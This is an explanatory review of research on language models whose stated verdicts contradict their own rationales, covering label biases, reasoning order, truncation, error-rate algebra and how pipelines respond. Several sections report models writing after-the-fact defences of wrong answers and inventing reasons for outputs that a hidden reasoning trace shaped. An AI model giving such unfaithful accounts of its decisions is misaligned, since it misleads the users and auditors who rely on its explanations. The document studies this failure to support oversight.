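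Seven of the 20 answers for the second profile mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving. Jo scored the answers by matching phrases, so some of the other five may be unclear rather than contradictory.

Jo attributes the failures to the instructions that put the conclusion first. The long prompt ruined the answers in the experiment, but it differed from the short one in many ways besides order. The experiment also tested only one question, with the model's extended thinking switched off. Jo's explanation is a reasonable conjecture, and the tests on prime numbers and flights give it some independent support.

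It is harder to explain why the rationale follows the facts of the case in some outputs and not others. The required analysis made Claude restate the purpose of the trip, and GPT-4's "Yes" answers on the hospital records included findings copied from them, such as "alert and interactive". Copying evidence into the rationale may make it more likely to follow those facts, but this is a conjecture, and there is evidence against it. GPT-4 had the full list of flights in its prompt and still invented connections to support its "Yes".

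Zhang and colleagues offer two other conjectures about what caused the contradictions on hospital records. GPT-4 may have misprocessed some records, or it may have answered "Yes" because a patient was at risk of the condition in future. The second explanation fits the prompt that asked GPT-4 to "consider the possibility" of impairment, since a condition can be possible when the record shows no sign of it. But the prompt that gave a definition and asked whether the criteria were met produced just as many contradictions, and future risk does not appear in any of the three outputs they print.

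Some contradictions may be late corrections. Zhang, Press and colleagues found a few answers in which GPT-4 acknowledged its initial mistake, and they suggest training models to do this more often. That would help people who read the whole answer, but a program that reads only the first word would record the wrong verdict beside a rationale that refutes it. Such training could well raise the contradiction rate of verdict-first outputs.

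### Default answers

A model may favour one answer before it has considered the case. GPT-4's many wrong "Yes" answers on hospital records look like such a default, but models have no general tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that rewriting a question in yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish, and that the models leaned towards "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "Yes" and others towards "No".

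"Yes" is also several things at once. It is a word, it usually comes first in the list of options, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by putting moral dilemmas to ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in about 1.35 million trials. The questions asked sometimes whether the model approved of an action and sometimes whether it opposed it, and the options appeared in both orders. For each order Huang calculated

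d = P("yes" to "do you approve?") − P("no" to "do you oppose?").

A model that treats the two questions as opposites scores 0. One that always says "no" scores −1, and one that always says "yes" scores +1. Averaging d over the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between the two values of d gives the effect of its position.

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the position, which implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The model therefore tended to say "no" whether the question asked about approval or opposition.

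Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, still preferred whichever label meant agreeing with what the question proposed, by 0.42 on the same scale. The conventional check for yes-no bias gave it −0.08, which is close to no bias. Requesting reasoning changed these biases but did not generally remove them, although Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting.

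This shows experimentally that defaults affect labels. That they also produce contradictions is an inference, because Huang did not ask for a label and a rationale in the same output. The inference is plausible because, when the models stated their decisions in free text and a second model transcribed them, the results correlated well with the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales (a median of 0.87). Defaults seem to affect free text much less than one-word answers, so a model that writes a label and then a rationale could easily give a different decision in each.

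A model's default answer can also depend on the type of question. Zhang, Press and colleagues built their question sets so that the right answer was always "Yes" for the primes and always "No" for the senators and the flights. GPT-4 scored below 50% on all three sets, so it mostly said "No" about primes and "Yes" about senators and flights, a pattern that a preference for one word would not produce.

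### Labels that are easy to reverse

Some labels make it easy for a model to write the opposite of what its rationale supports. Suppose a model moderates comments and leans towards "no". If the question is whether a comment violates the rules, "no" means keep it. If the question is whether the comment complies, "no" means remove it. The same harmless comment could be kept under the first question and removed under the second, and if the model describes it as harmless both times, the second output is a contradiction. Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the effect on the label, but the effect on rationales is untested.

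The risk grows when the verdict is about another verdict. In the GPT-5-mini case described earlier, the grader had claimed that a draft contained an error, so calling the grader correct meant calling the draft incorrect. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* also records a case in which the model rejected a grader's mistaken claim in the rationale but accepted it in the verdict. The nested labels may have caused these contradictions, but the examples can't establish that because nobody reran them with plainer labels.

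Label strings can also cause parsing errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a judge model to mark answers CORRECT or INCORRECT. The parser searched for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that string, it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. Any explanation of why an answer was wrong would then have appeared beside a verdict of CORRECT. The researchers noticed only because the totals were impossible given the transcripts they had read. Pairs such as "pass" and "fail", where neither label contains the other, avoid the problem.

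### Two labels for an ambiguous case

A prompt that allows only two labels forces a choice even when the evidence supports neither. Suppose a model that could also answer "undecided" would give that label probability 0.50, "machine-written" 0.28 and "human-written" 0.22. If the prompt removes "undecided" and the other two labels keep their proportions, their probabilities become 0.56 and 0.44. The label is then close to a coin toss, but the rationale is not restricted in this way and may describe evidence for either side.

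In their study of machine-written text, Ji and colleagues also let six models answer "undecided". With this third option, the models' average detection performance improved by 5.6% and the proportion of faulty explanations fell by 13.3%. GPT-4o's F1 score on texts it had written rose from 73.5 to 79.7 for the labels and from 67.0 to 72.0 for the explanations. Smaller models gained less.

Ji and colleagues suggest that allowing only two labels "may lead to inconsistent reasoning". In their example, a model labelled a formal passage about economic policy as machine-written. It first explained that the formal tone suggested a human author, then added that language models can imitate this style, and so reached the label it had already given. The explanation starts from evidence for the opposite label but ends by supporting the one given, so it isn't quite a contradiction.

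The experiment shows that the three-label version had better explanations, but not that forced labels cause contradictions, because the annotators' category of faulty explanations is much broader than contradiction. Where the binary label was right and the explanation wrong, they attributed only 2% to 5% of the errors to incorrect reasoning and most to vague or superficial features of the text. The two versions also differed in more than the number of labels. Annotators who knew where each text came from decided which texts counted as undecided, and the output field was renamed from "answer" to "classification". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that renaming a field can change a model's accuracy on mathematics problems even when the structure stays the same. The link between forced choices and contradictions therefore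 remains a sensible conjecture.

### When the reasoning comes first

In a reasoning-first output, the model writes its rationale before choosing a label, which can change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared three ways of asking models about affordable housing: for a choice alone, for a choice and then a rationale, and for a rationale and then a choice. The table gives the share of choices that matched those the model made when asked for a choice alone.

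| Model | Choice first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma | 98.6% | 64.7% |

A rationale written after the verdict cannot change it, so the first column reflects only the effect of asking for a rationale, plus any randomness. The lower figures in the second column show that the order of writing can change the verdict, though not necessarily for the better. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which models that could see an image judged a statement about it correctly when they answered first and wrongly when they reasoned first. In one, the model turned a statement about what the picture showed into a question about what is typical in cooking. The reasoning was coherent and the verdict followed from it, so an auditor would find no contradiction.

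When a model writes its rationale before its label, the two may contradict each other for one of two reasons. The model may have settled on an answer before it reasoned. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset. Alternatively, the model may reason its way to the right conclusion and then write the wrong label.

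### Thirty-one correct chains

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) provide the clearest examples of the second possibility in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*. They tested five models on logic problems built from operators that combine two true-or-false values. Some operators were familiar, such as IF-THEN and XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. Others had invented names, such as ZENT, which was XOR renamed. The prompt gave the operator's full table and the values of the variables, then asked for the value of a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. Each step needs one lookup in the table, and its result feeds into the next step.

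Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of the 450 seven-step problems wrong (6.9%). In all 31, it worked through every step correctly, reached "True", and then gave "False" as its answer. In a second run on new problems, it got 34 of 300 wrong, and a program that checked the steps found the same pattern in each one.

| Operator | True when | Errors in 50, first run | Errors in 50, second run | Errors in 50, table lookup |
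|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-THEN | Not (first true, second false) | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| ZENT | Inputs differ | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| DREM | Inputs match | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| TARN | Both false | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| XOR | Inputs differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLIF | First true, second false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rao and colleagues then showed each of the 31 faulty outputs to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude gave the right value for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30, so the correct answer was readable in the text. But reading off the last step is a narrower task than solving the problem, and the question directed the model to the right line. This test does not show that Claude would have noticed the error without that help.

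The last column of the table reports an experiment in which a different prompt raised accuracy to 100%. The prompt told Claude to look up the relevant row at every step, write down the result and then complete a line that read "Final answer (True or False)". Claude's steps had already been correct, so better lookups cannot explain the gain. The explicit final line seems a likelier explanation, since the standard prompt had asked for only "True" or "False" and Claude wrote about 350 tokens anyway. Rao and colleagues did not test the final line separately, so the experiment shows that the prompt as a whole works but not which part of it matters.

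Rao and colleagues also reran the seven-step problems at three levels of randomness. The rate of correct chains with wrong answers barely changed, from 57 in 900 at the lowest level to 53 at the middle one and 51 at the highest. They conclude that the failure is structural rather than random, but the evidence is only partly convincing. The 31 problems that had originally failed were much more likely than average to fail again, but only 46% of them did so at the lowest setting.

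Why Claude writes "False" after computing "True" is a matter of conjecture. Rao and colleagues suggest that it defaults to "False" at the end of a long chain of reasoning, as uncertainty builds up. They also suggest that seven steps is a threshold for this model, since the problem nearly vanished at eight. The results for ZENT and XOR are also hard to explain, because the two have identical tables, yet Claude made 19 errors on one and none on the other over the two runs. Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of the name on five-step problems, but the unfamiliar name does seem to matter at seven steps.

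The failure is also narrow, since GPT-4o solved almost every seven-step problem of this kind. The pattern doesn't depend on repeating one operator, because 17 of Claude's 19 errors in chains that mixed several operators had correct reasoning and a wrong answer. On two-step problems, GPT-4o often gave a one-word answer with no working, and it got only 36% of the TARN problems right. In a separate test, its accuracy on these rose from 33% to 100% when it was told to show its reasoning. This is direct evidence that verdict-first outputs are limited because the model has to reach its label in a single step.

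### Mismatches after different kinds of training

The way a model learned to reason may affect how well its answers follow from its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for "think-answer mismatch", where an answer does not fit the reasoning before it. They collected wrong answers from three differently trained models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They then used a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer matched its reasoning.

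| Model | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | Worked examples only | 1.0% | 1.7% |

A model that learns from worked examples imitates long solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems itself and is rewarded when a program confirms its answer. When the distilled model was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, it reasoned its way to Freddie Keppard with some hesitation, then answered Fred Hager.

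The mismatch rates count only wrong answers in the denominator, so they understate the differences between models that make different numbers of errors. DeepMath-Zero answered 5.9% of SimpleQA questions and 34.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. If its mismatch rates apply to all its wrong answers, then wrong answers with mismatches make up about 4.3% of its SimpleQA outputs and 2.8% of its TriviaQA outputs. The corresponding figures for GLM-4-Z1-32B are 0.9% and 0.3%. Including mismatches with correct answers would raise the figures for both models.

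Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone teaches a model the outward form of reasoning but neglects the connection between the reasoning and the answer. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the answer, because the reward is then no higher when the reasoning leads to that answer. But the evidence is a correlation across three models that also differ in other ways. DeepMath-Zero started from a model with 7 billion parameters, GLM-4-Z1-32B has 32 billion, and the two come from different families. Yao and colleagues trained none of the models themselves and acknowledge that a proper test would control the training. They also give the size of the distilled model as 32 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another.

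The lowest rates deserve particular caution because Yao and colleagues do not say how often Qwen3-32B wrongly reports a mismatch, and an error rate of 1% would be enough to produce the figures for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The gap between 1% and more than 4% is harder to attribute to such errors.

### The order of fields

Developers often ask models to answer in named fields, for instance in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The order of the fields determines whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first. Jo cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which strict formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. Jo attributes the drop to the model having to fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning. How the order affects contradictions is less clear, since small judge models gave verdicts that matched their critiques more often when the verdict came first.

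A model may also ignore the order in the request. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models labelled 17 statements about a contract in one response. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, returned valid labels in all 180 test responses but sorted them alphabetically by identifier, whatever order the prompt requested. If it did the same with ordinary field names, it would put "explanation" before "verdict", but "answer" before "explanation" and "label" before "rationale". The study did not test this, but a developer who relies on a field order can check it in the raw output.

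Diffusion language models fill in many positions over several passes instead of generating one token after another, so an answer at the top of the page may be among the last parts they finalize. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such models with prompts that require the answer either before or after the reasoning.

### Many criteria in one call

When a judge grades several criteria in one response, each verdict depends on everything written for the earlier criteria as well as on its own rationale. A run of "true" verdicts could make another "true" more likely even after a critical comment. This could explain why the small judge became more lenient and less consistent when it graded a whole rubric at once. The comparison shows that batching had an effect, but the explanation is still a conjecture.

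Requesting several verdicts in one call can also separate them from their rationales. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, asked for verdicts on five criteria together or one at a time. Judges gave rationales for 98.7% of the expected verdicts in separate calls and 90.0% in joint calls, where one judge gave them for only 75.6%. A missing rationale could lead to a contradiction if a parser built to read five rationales attaches the comment on one criterion to the verdict on the next.

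The position of a question in the prompt can also matter. In an example from *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, GPT-5.6 Terra had to decide whether a contract allowed a company to share confidential information with its employees. It correctly answered "not mentioned" when this question came first in the prompt and wrongly answered "contradiction" when it came last, although the label appeared fifteenth in both outputs. In this one matched pair, the label changed with the question's position while the evidence stayed the same.

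### Reasoning that runs out of room

Providers limit the number of tokens in a response, so when the reasoning comes first, a response that reaches the limit loses its verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of a judge's responses were unreadable because the verdict lay beyond a limit of 4,096 tokens. Requiring a complete structure, with the explanation before the verdict, reduced that share to about zero. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models answered slightly fewer competition mathematics problems with reasoning switched on than without it, because more of their runs reached a limit of 32,768 tokens.

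These results show that truncation removes verdicts. It produces a contradiction only if something supplies a verdict anyway. For example, a program might record a default label or take the last "accept" or "reject" in the unfinished text, even if the model was about to qualify that sentence. The effect on scores can be large. GPT-4o appeared to solve only 44% of Rao and colleagues' five-step ZENT problems with a limit of 256 tokens, but it solved all of them with a limit of 2,048.

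*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) illustrates how several of these failures can look alike. Readers examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong number and found that in 434 (62%) the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of the 434 were truncated, some contradicted the answer, some described a procedure without carrying it out, and some confirmed a number the model had written before it began to count. Only the contradictory traces fit the definition used here, so the contradiction rate is far below 62%.

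### A second, hidden trace

A model that writes a separate reasoning trace can take its verdict from the trace and then write a new rationale that leaves out or replaces the trace's reasons.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that a model can invent a reason for an output that its trace shaped. The researchers inserted a passage into a model's trace that discouraged it from naming, for instance, Einstein in a list of scientists. When asked later why he was missing, a model could explain that his work was mostly complete before the 20th century, although the question was about that century and he appeared in about 99% of normal answers. The invented reason supports the omission, so the output would pass a check of the verdict against the rationale. Hidden traces might also produce rationales that oppose the verdict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

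An apparent conflict between a trace and an answer may also come from how the provider displays the reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* points out that some companies show users only a summary of the hidden reasoning. If the summary leaves out the step where the model switched verdicts, readers will see reasons for one verdict followed by the other, even though the full trace led to the answer given.

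## Whether the verdict or the rationale is more often right

If a task has two labels and the rationale contradicts the verdict, exactly one of them is right. If the payroll applicant deserves an interview, the "reject" verdict is wrong and the rationale recommending her is right. With three or more labels, both can be wrong. A model could label a news story about an election "sport" and argue that it belongs under "business".

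### Two error rates

Let a be the share of outputs whose stated verdict is wrong and b the share whose implied verdict is wrong, counting only outputs with a clear rationale. Suppose for now that the errors are independent, so that a wrong verdict does not make a wrong rationale any more likely. A contradiction can then arise in two ways:

- The verdict is wrong and the rationale is right, with probability a(1 − b).
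- The verdict is right and the rationale is wrong, with probability b(1 − a).

The contradiction rate is the sum, a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Given a contradiction, the verdict is the wrong half with probability

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

If the verdict is wrong 15% of the time, the rationale is wrong 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, then only the verdict is wrong in 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of outputs, and only the rationale is wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. Assuming the two contradict each other whenever exactly one is wrong, contradictions make up 18.5% of outputs, and the verdict is wrong in 77% of them.

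Swapping the two error rates leaves the number of contradictions unchanged, but the verdict is now wrong in only 23% of them, so it is the half to believe. If the rates are equal, a contradiction doesn't indicate which half is right, even when each is right 99% of the time. The chance that only the verdict is wrong exceeds the chance that only the rationale is wrong by a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b, where a is the verdict's error rate and b is the rationale's. When the two contradict each other, the rationale is therefore more likely to be right whenever verdicts are wrong more often than rationales.

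The error rates can also depend on the label. With the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted none of Jin and Chen's faulty HumanEval programs and rejected more than 70% of the correct ones. Every "Yes" was therefore right, and any rationale arguing against one was wrong. But about 41% of its "No" verdicts were wrong, so a rationale that favoured the program beside a "No" was much more likely to be right.

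### When the errors are correlated

Errors in the verdict and the rationale are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same case and writes one half after seeing the other. If c is the share of outputs in which both halves are wrong, the contradiction rate is a + b − 2c, and the verdict is the wrong half of a contradictory output with probability (a − c) / (a + b − 2c). The table keeps a at 15% and b at 5%.

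| Both halves wrong (c) | Contradiction rate | Contradictions with a wrong verdict | Wrong verdicts among agreeing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (independent errors) | 18.5% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 3.5% |
| 5% (the maximum) | 10% | 100% | 5.6% |

Correlation between the verdict and the rationale never changes which is more likely to be right when they contradict each other, since a − c is larger than b − c whenever a is larger than b. It makes contradictions rarer and increases the share in which the more accurate of the two is right. But it also leaves more errors in outputs whose verdict and rationale agree, where an audit for contradictions cannot find them.

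The hospital records show how strongly errors in the stated verdict and in the verdict implied by the rationale can be correlated. With Zhang and colleagues' fifth impairment prompt, the stated verdict was wrong for 18 of the 87 patients, the implied verdict was wrong for 10, and both were wrong for 9. If the errors had been independent, both verdicts would have been wrong for about 2 patients, and there would have been about 24 contradictions. There were 10, and the stated verdict was wrong in 9 of them.

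The auditor's mistakes also count towards b. If an auditor misreads 10% of rationales at random, a true b of 5% appears to be 14%. With a at 15%, the verdict would be wrong in only 52% of the flagged cases, so the rationale would hardly be worth following instead of the verdict.

A team can check a sample of its contradictions against the truth instead of estimating a and b, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the verdict is wrong in 38 of 50 sampled contradictions, the share among all its contradictions could plausibly be between 63% and 86%.

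### Words that oppose the label

A rationale's wording might also reveal that a label is wrong without implying a different label. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* looked for such a signal in the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model labelled 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative (96.5% correct), 7,458 news articles by topic (84.7%) and 70,000 short descriptions by the kind of thing they described (96.9%), and explained each label.

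The study also trained simple classifiers that give every word a weight for or against each label. For each text, it took up to five words that most supported a classifier's decision and up to five that most opposed it, and measured what share of them DeepSeek's explanation mentioned. These are the results for one classifier, logistic regression:

| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned: right label | Supporting words mentioned: wrong label | Opposing words mentioned: right label | Opposing words mentioned: wrong label |
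|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News articles | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

The pattern held for a second type of classifier, a linear support vector machine, and when the study used three or seven words instead of five. But the effect on any single output is small, since a rise of 7 to 9 percentage points in a list of five opposing words is less than half a word per explanation.

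The study's asymmetry score is the drop in supporting words plus the rise in opposing words. The reported scores are 0.30 for descriptions, 0.27 for news and 0.13 for reviews. The news score matches the support vector machine's results, while the other two match logistic regression's. Logistic regression would give about 0.16 for news, much closer to the score for reviews.

A more serious problem is how the paper defines "opposing" words. It describes them as evidence against the predicted label, but its detailed method scores them against the simple classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek's. Suppose a review is negative and the classifier labels it correctly, but DeepSeek calls it positive because of the word "charming". The method counts "charming" as an opposing word, although it supports DeepSeek's label. An explanation that cites it would be consistent with DeepSeek's wrong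 verdict.

One of the study's experiments makes this reading more likely. DeepSeek's accuracy was 87.7% when the researchers deleted the opposing words from the news articles and 85.4% when they deleted random words. The change corrected 270 labels and made 98 correct ones wrong. The opposing words had apparently been pulling DeepSeek towards wrong labels, so its explanations would naturally cite them. The asymmetry may therefore come from rationales that agree with wrong verdicts, and it's weak evidence about contradictions.

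### Predicting errors from the rationale alone

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, tested whether a rationale's wording can show which labels are wrong. They used transcripts of 63 school mathematics lessons in which trained educators had marked six kinds of teaching move, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasons. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same transcripts and briefly explained each move they found, which produced 30,300 labels with rationales.

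The researchers then trained five standard classifiers on 80% of the rationales to predict whether the accompanying label was right, using only the words in the rationale and not the transcript. The best was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, which had an accuracy of 81.1%, a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 score of 0.830 on the remaining 6,110 cases.

Together, these figures imply that the class the classifier was meant to detect made up about 54% of the cases. Always guessing that class would have given an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 0.70, so the wording does carry information. But the paper is unclear about which class this was, because the abstract connects the recall figure with finding wrong labels and the results section connects it with keeping right ones. If the results section is correct, the classifier caught about 76% of the wrong labels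 instead of 85%. On either reading, roughly half of the models' labels were wrong, so this task is much harder than the ones DeepSeek was given.

The classifier may also have used two other kinds of information. Rationales often reveal which move the model chose, and errors are more common for some moves than others. Also, four models labelled the same lessons, and Ahtisham and colleagues do not report keeping all the rationales for one utterance on the same side of the train-test split. The classifier could have learned from GPT-5's rationale that an utterance was difficult and then been tested on o3's rationale for the same utterance.

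F1 scores exceeded 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but were 0.75 for Claude. Separate classifiers for each move scored 0.86 for pressing for accuracy, 0.78 for restating, and below 0.5 for both pressing for reasoning and getting students to relate to one another's ideas. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that detection may become harder as models write wrong rationales more fluently.

In the same paper, rationales for wrong labels were usually longer and hedged more, with words such as "might" and "could". Rationales for right labels used more causal words such as "because", at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. Even at the higher rate, only about one 22-word rationale in 25 would contain such a word. The paper's example of hedging is also doubtful. The model wrote that the teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Here "might" is part of the teacher's point about a floating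 object and doesn't express the model's uncertainty about its label.

The words tied to particular moves are more informative, and some of them point to contradictions. Rationales for correct "restating" labels tended to include "verbatim" or "exactly", while those for wrong ones included "clarify" or "rephrase". One wrong "restating" label came with the rationale that the teacher had repeated a key part while changing the words. Restating means repeating a student's words exactly, so this rationale supports a different label, probably "revoicing", which covers paraphrase. The study did not count such cases, so its F1 score does not separate contradictions from rationales that wrongly support a wrong label.

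### Responses to a contradiction

Someone who finds a contradiction can keep the stated verdict, adopt the one the rationale implies, ask the model again, discard the output or send the case to a person. The table shows the share of final labels that would be wrong in the two-label example, assuming verdict and rationale errors are independent.

| Response | Final error if a = 15%, b = 5% | Final error if a = 5%, b = 15% |
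|---|---|---|
| Keep the stated verdict | 15% | 5% |
| Adopt the implied verdict | 5% | 15% |
| Ask again and follow the majority | 3.5–15% | 1.7–5% |
| Discard the output | 0.9% of those kept | 0.9% of those kept |
| Send it to a person who is right 95% of the time | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Adopting the verdict that the rationale implies takes no extra work once an auditor has read the rationales, but it is the riskiest choice if b is unknown. It is also the choice that has been tested most directly. Zhang and colleagues relabelled GPT-4's answers on hospital records this way, and most of the changes were right. That result covers only one model, which gave far too many "Yes" answers.

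Asking again helps only if the new answer can differ from the old one. The lower figures in the table assume that errors in the new verdict are independent of everything before it, and the higher ones assume that the model always repeats its first verdict. When Rao and colleagues had models reread their own correct logic steps and report the result, the models nearly always did so correctly. But that task is closer to inferring the verdict the steps imply than to judging the case afresh.

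*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) tested a more elaborate form of asking again on competition mathematics. It divided each reasoning trace into steps, had the model finish the problem from each step, and took the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose by up to 13% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and by up to 10% on those from 2025. These gains were measured on all the problems, not only those with contradictory outputs. The method may also work less well when there are only two possible verdicts, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem can scatter over many numbers, while a model that leans towards "no" can give the same wrong verdict every time.

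Discarding contradictory cases suits someone who is building a dataset and can do without 18.5% of it. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), researchers had a language model label sentences, highlight the words that justified each label and explain its reasoning. They kept only the sentences whose label matched the known correct one. This removes wrong labels but would keep a right label whose explanation argued for the opposite. Discarding contradictions would remove such cases and doesn't require known answers. But it keeps every case in which the label and explanation are both wrong, because they agree, and the cases it removes are probably harder than average. It also leaves an applicant or a patient without a decision.

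Sending contradictory cases to people is expensive, but it works whether the verdict or the rationale is more often right. The evidence for it comes from disagreements between people and models, not from contradictions between verdicts and rationales. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) covers the stage of a systematic review when researchers read titles and abstracts to choose relevant papers. In one review, both human screeners missed a paper that both models had included. The screeners changed some of their decisions after the models' rationales drew attention to evidence they had overlooked. Ahtisham and colleagues propose sending suspicious labels to human reviewers, but they tested only the classifier that would select those labels.

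Showing a reviewer both the verdict and the rationale could bias the decision. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied people reading a model's moral reasoning, some of which contained errors. Readers noticed contradictions and invented claims more reliably than omissions. But their trust in the reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether they had found an error. A reviewer might therefore side with whichever of the two matches a first impression, so it would be safer to decide the case before reading either.

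For code, a program can also test a proposed repair. Jin and Chen's filter tests the repair in every rejection that includes one, whether or not the rationale contradicts the verdict.

### Pipelines that keep only the label

All these responses require having both the verdict and the rationale. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), the basic prompt ends with "Only return the result: include or exclude." Another version tells the model to think step by step and then gives the same instruction. A pipeline like this never receives a rationale, so it can't detect a contradiction. The training program in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also uses only the verdicts.

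People who receive only the rationale have the opposite problem. Suppose the employer's software stores "reject" for the payroll applicant and puts the rationale in her letter. She reads that she would be a strong hire, but nobody calls her, and neither she nor the employer has reason to think something went wrong.

*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a screening tool that stores the model's estimated probability that a paper belongs in the review, along with its reasons and evidence, and shows them beside the title and abstract when a person checks the decision. The tool turns the probability into a decision with a threshold, which can itself make the decision contradict the reasons. If a team sets the threshold at 0.2 to avoid missing papers, the tool will include some papers whose stored reasons argue for exclusion.

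Some teams ask the model only for judgments on the separate criteria and combine them with a fixed rule, which guarantees that the decision follows from the judgments. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) points out that a model's own overall decision can contradict its criterion judgments, for instance when it writes the decision first. But if the fixed rule requires a paper to meet every criterion, one wrong judgment can exclude a relevant paper. With six criteria and independent judgments that are each right 95% of the time, the rule would wrongly exclude about 26% of relevant papers. Allowing one failed criterion would reduce that to about 3% but would let in more irrelevant papers.

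## What contradictions show about the link between explanation and decision

A contradiction shows that a rationale and its verdict disagree in one output, but it shows much less about how the two are connected in the far more common outputs where they agree. Three views of that connection are plausible, and researchers cannot decide between them by counting contradictions. They have to change something, such as the label or the reasoning, and observe what else changes.

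### Three views of the connection

On one view, the model judges each case twice. It bases the verdict on whatever it has computed about the case by then, plus any preference for a particular word or position, and it bases the rationale largely on the facts of the case. The two usually agree because both are usually right. Huang's results fit this view, since default answers seemed to affect models' one-word verdicts much more than their free text. So do the cases in which GPT-4 answered "Yes" about a hospital record and then copied out findings that pointed to "No". If this view is right, the rationale doesn't explain the verdict, though it may be more accurate.

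Another possibility is that the model makes a single decision, which the rationale describes correctly, but writes the wrong label. The best evidence for this comes from Claude Sonnet 4's errors on long logic problems, where every step was right and only the last word was wrong. In a verdict-first output, the error would happen inside the network, between the decision and the token that should express it. If this is right, contradictions are no reason to distrust the model's other explanations, and an auditor could correct a contradictory verdict by following its rationale.

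The most sceptical view is that the model writes the rationale mainly to suit the verdict, whatever led to that verdict. Two findings support this view. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote defences of their wrong yes-or-no answers, and small judge models that wrote the verdict first were more self-consistent. On this view, contradictions are the few cases in which the facts in the prompt influenced the rationale more than the verdict did. Rationales that agree with their verdicts are then more worrying, because the model would have argued just as readily for the opposite verdict.

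### Why the contradiction rate cannot decide

The formula for independent errors, which combines the share of wrong verdicts (a) with the share of wrong rationales (b), needs one addition. Let c be the chance that the rationale simply argues for the stated verdict. Such rationales never contradict the verdict, so only the remaining share, 1 − c, can produce contradictions, and b now covers only that share:

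contradiction rate = (1 − c) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

| Wrong verdicts (a) | Wrong independent rationales (b) | Copied rationales (c) | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 50% | 9.3% |
| 6% | 4% | 0% | 9.5% |

The two models have almost the same contradiction rate, although one writes half its rationales to order and the other writes none that way.

A high contradiction rate still shows that many rationales do not copy the verdict. If verdicts and independent rationales are each right more often than not, the expression in square brackets cannot exceed one half, so the share of rationales that are not copies must be at least twice the contradiction rate. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 11.5% of the hospital records under the first impairment prompt, so at least 23% of its rationales were not copies. A rate of 2% would show only that at least 4% were not copies, so a low rate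 is compatible with almost any amount of copying.

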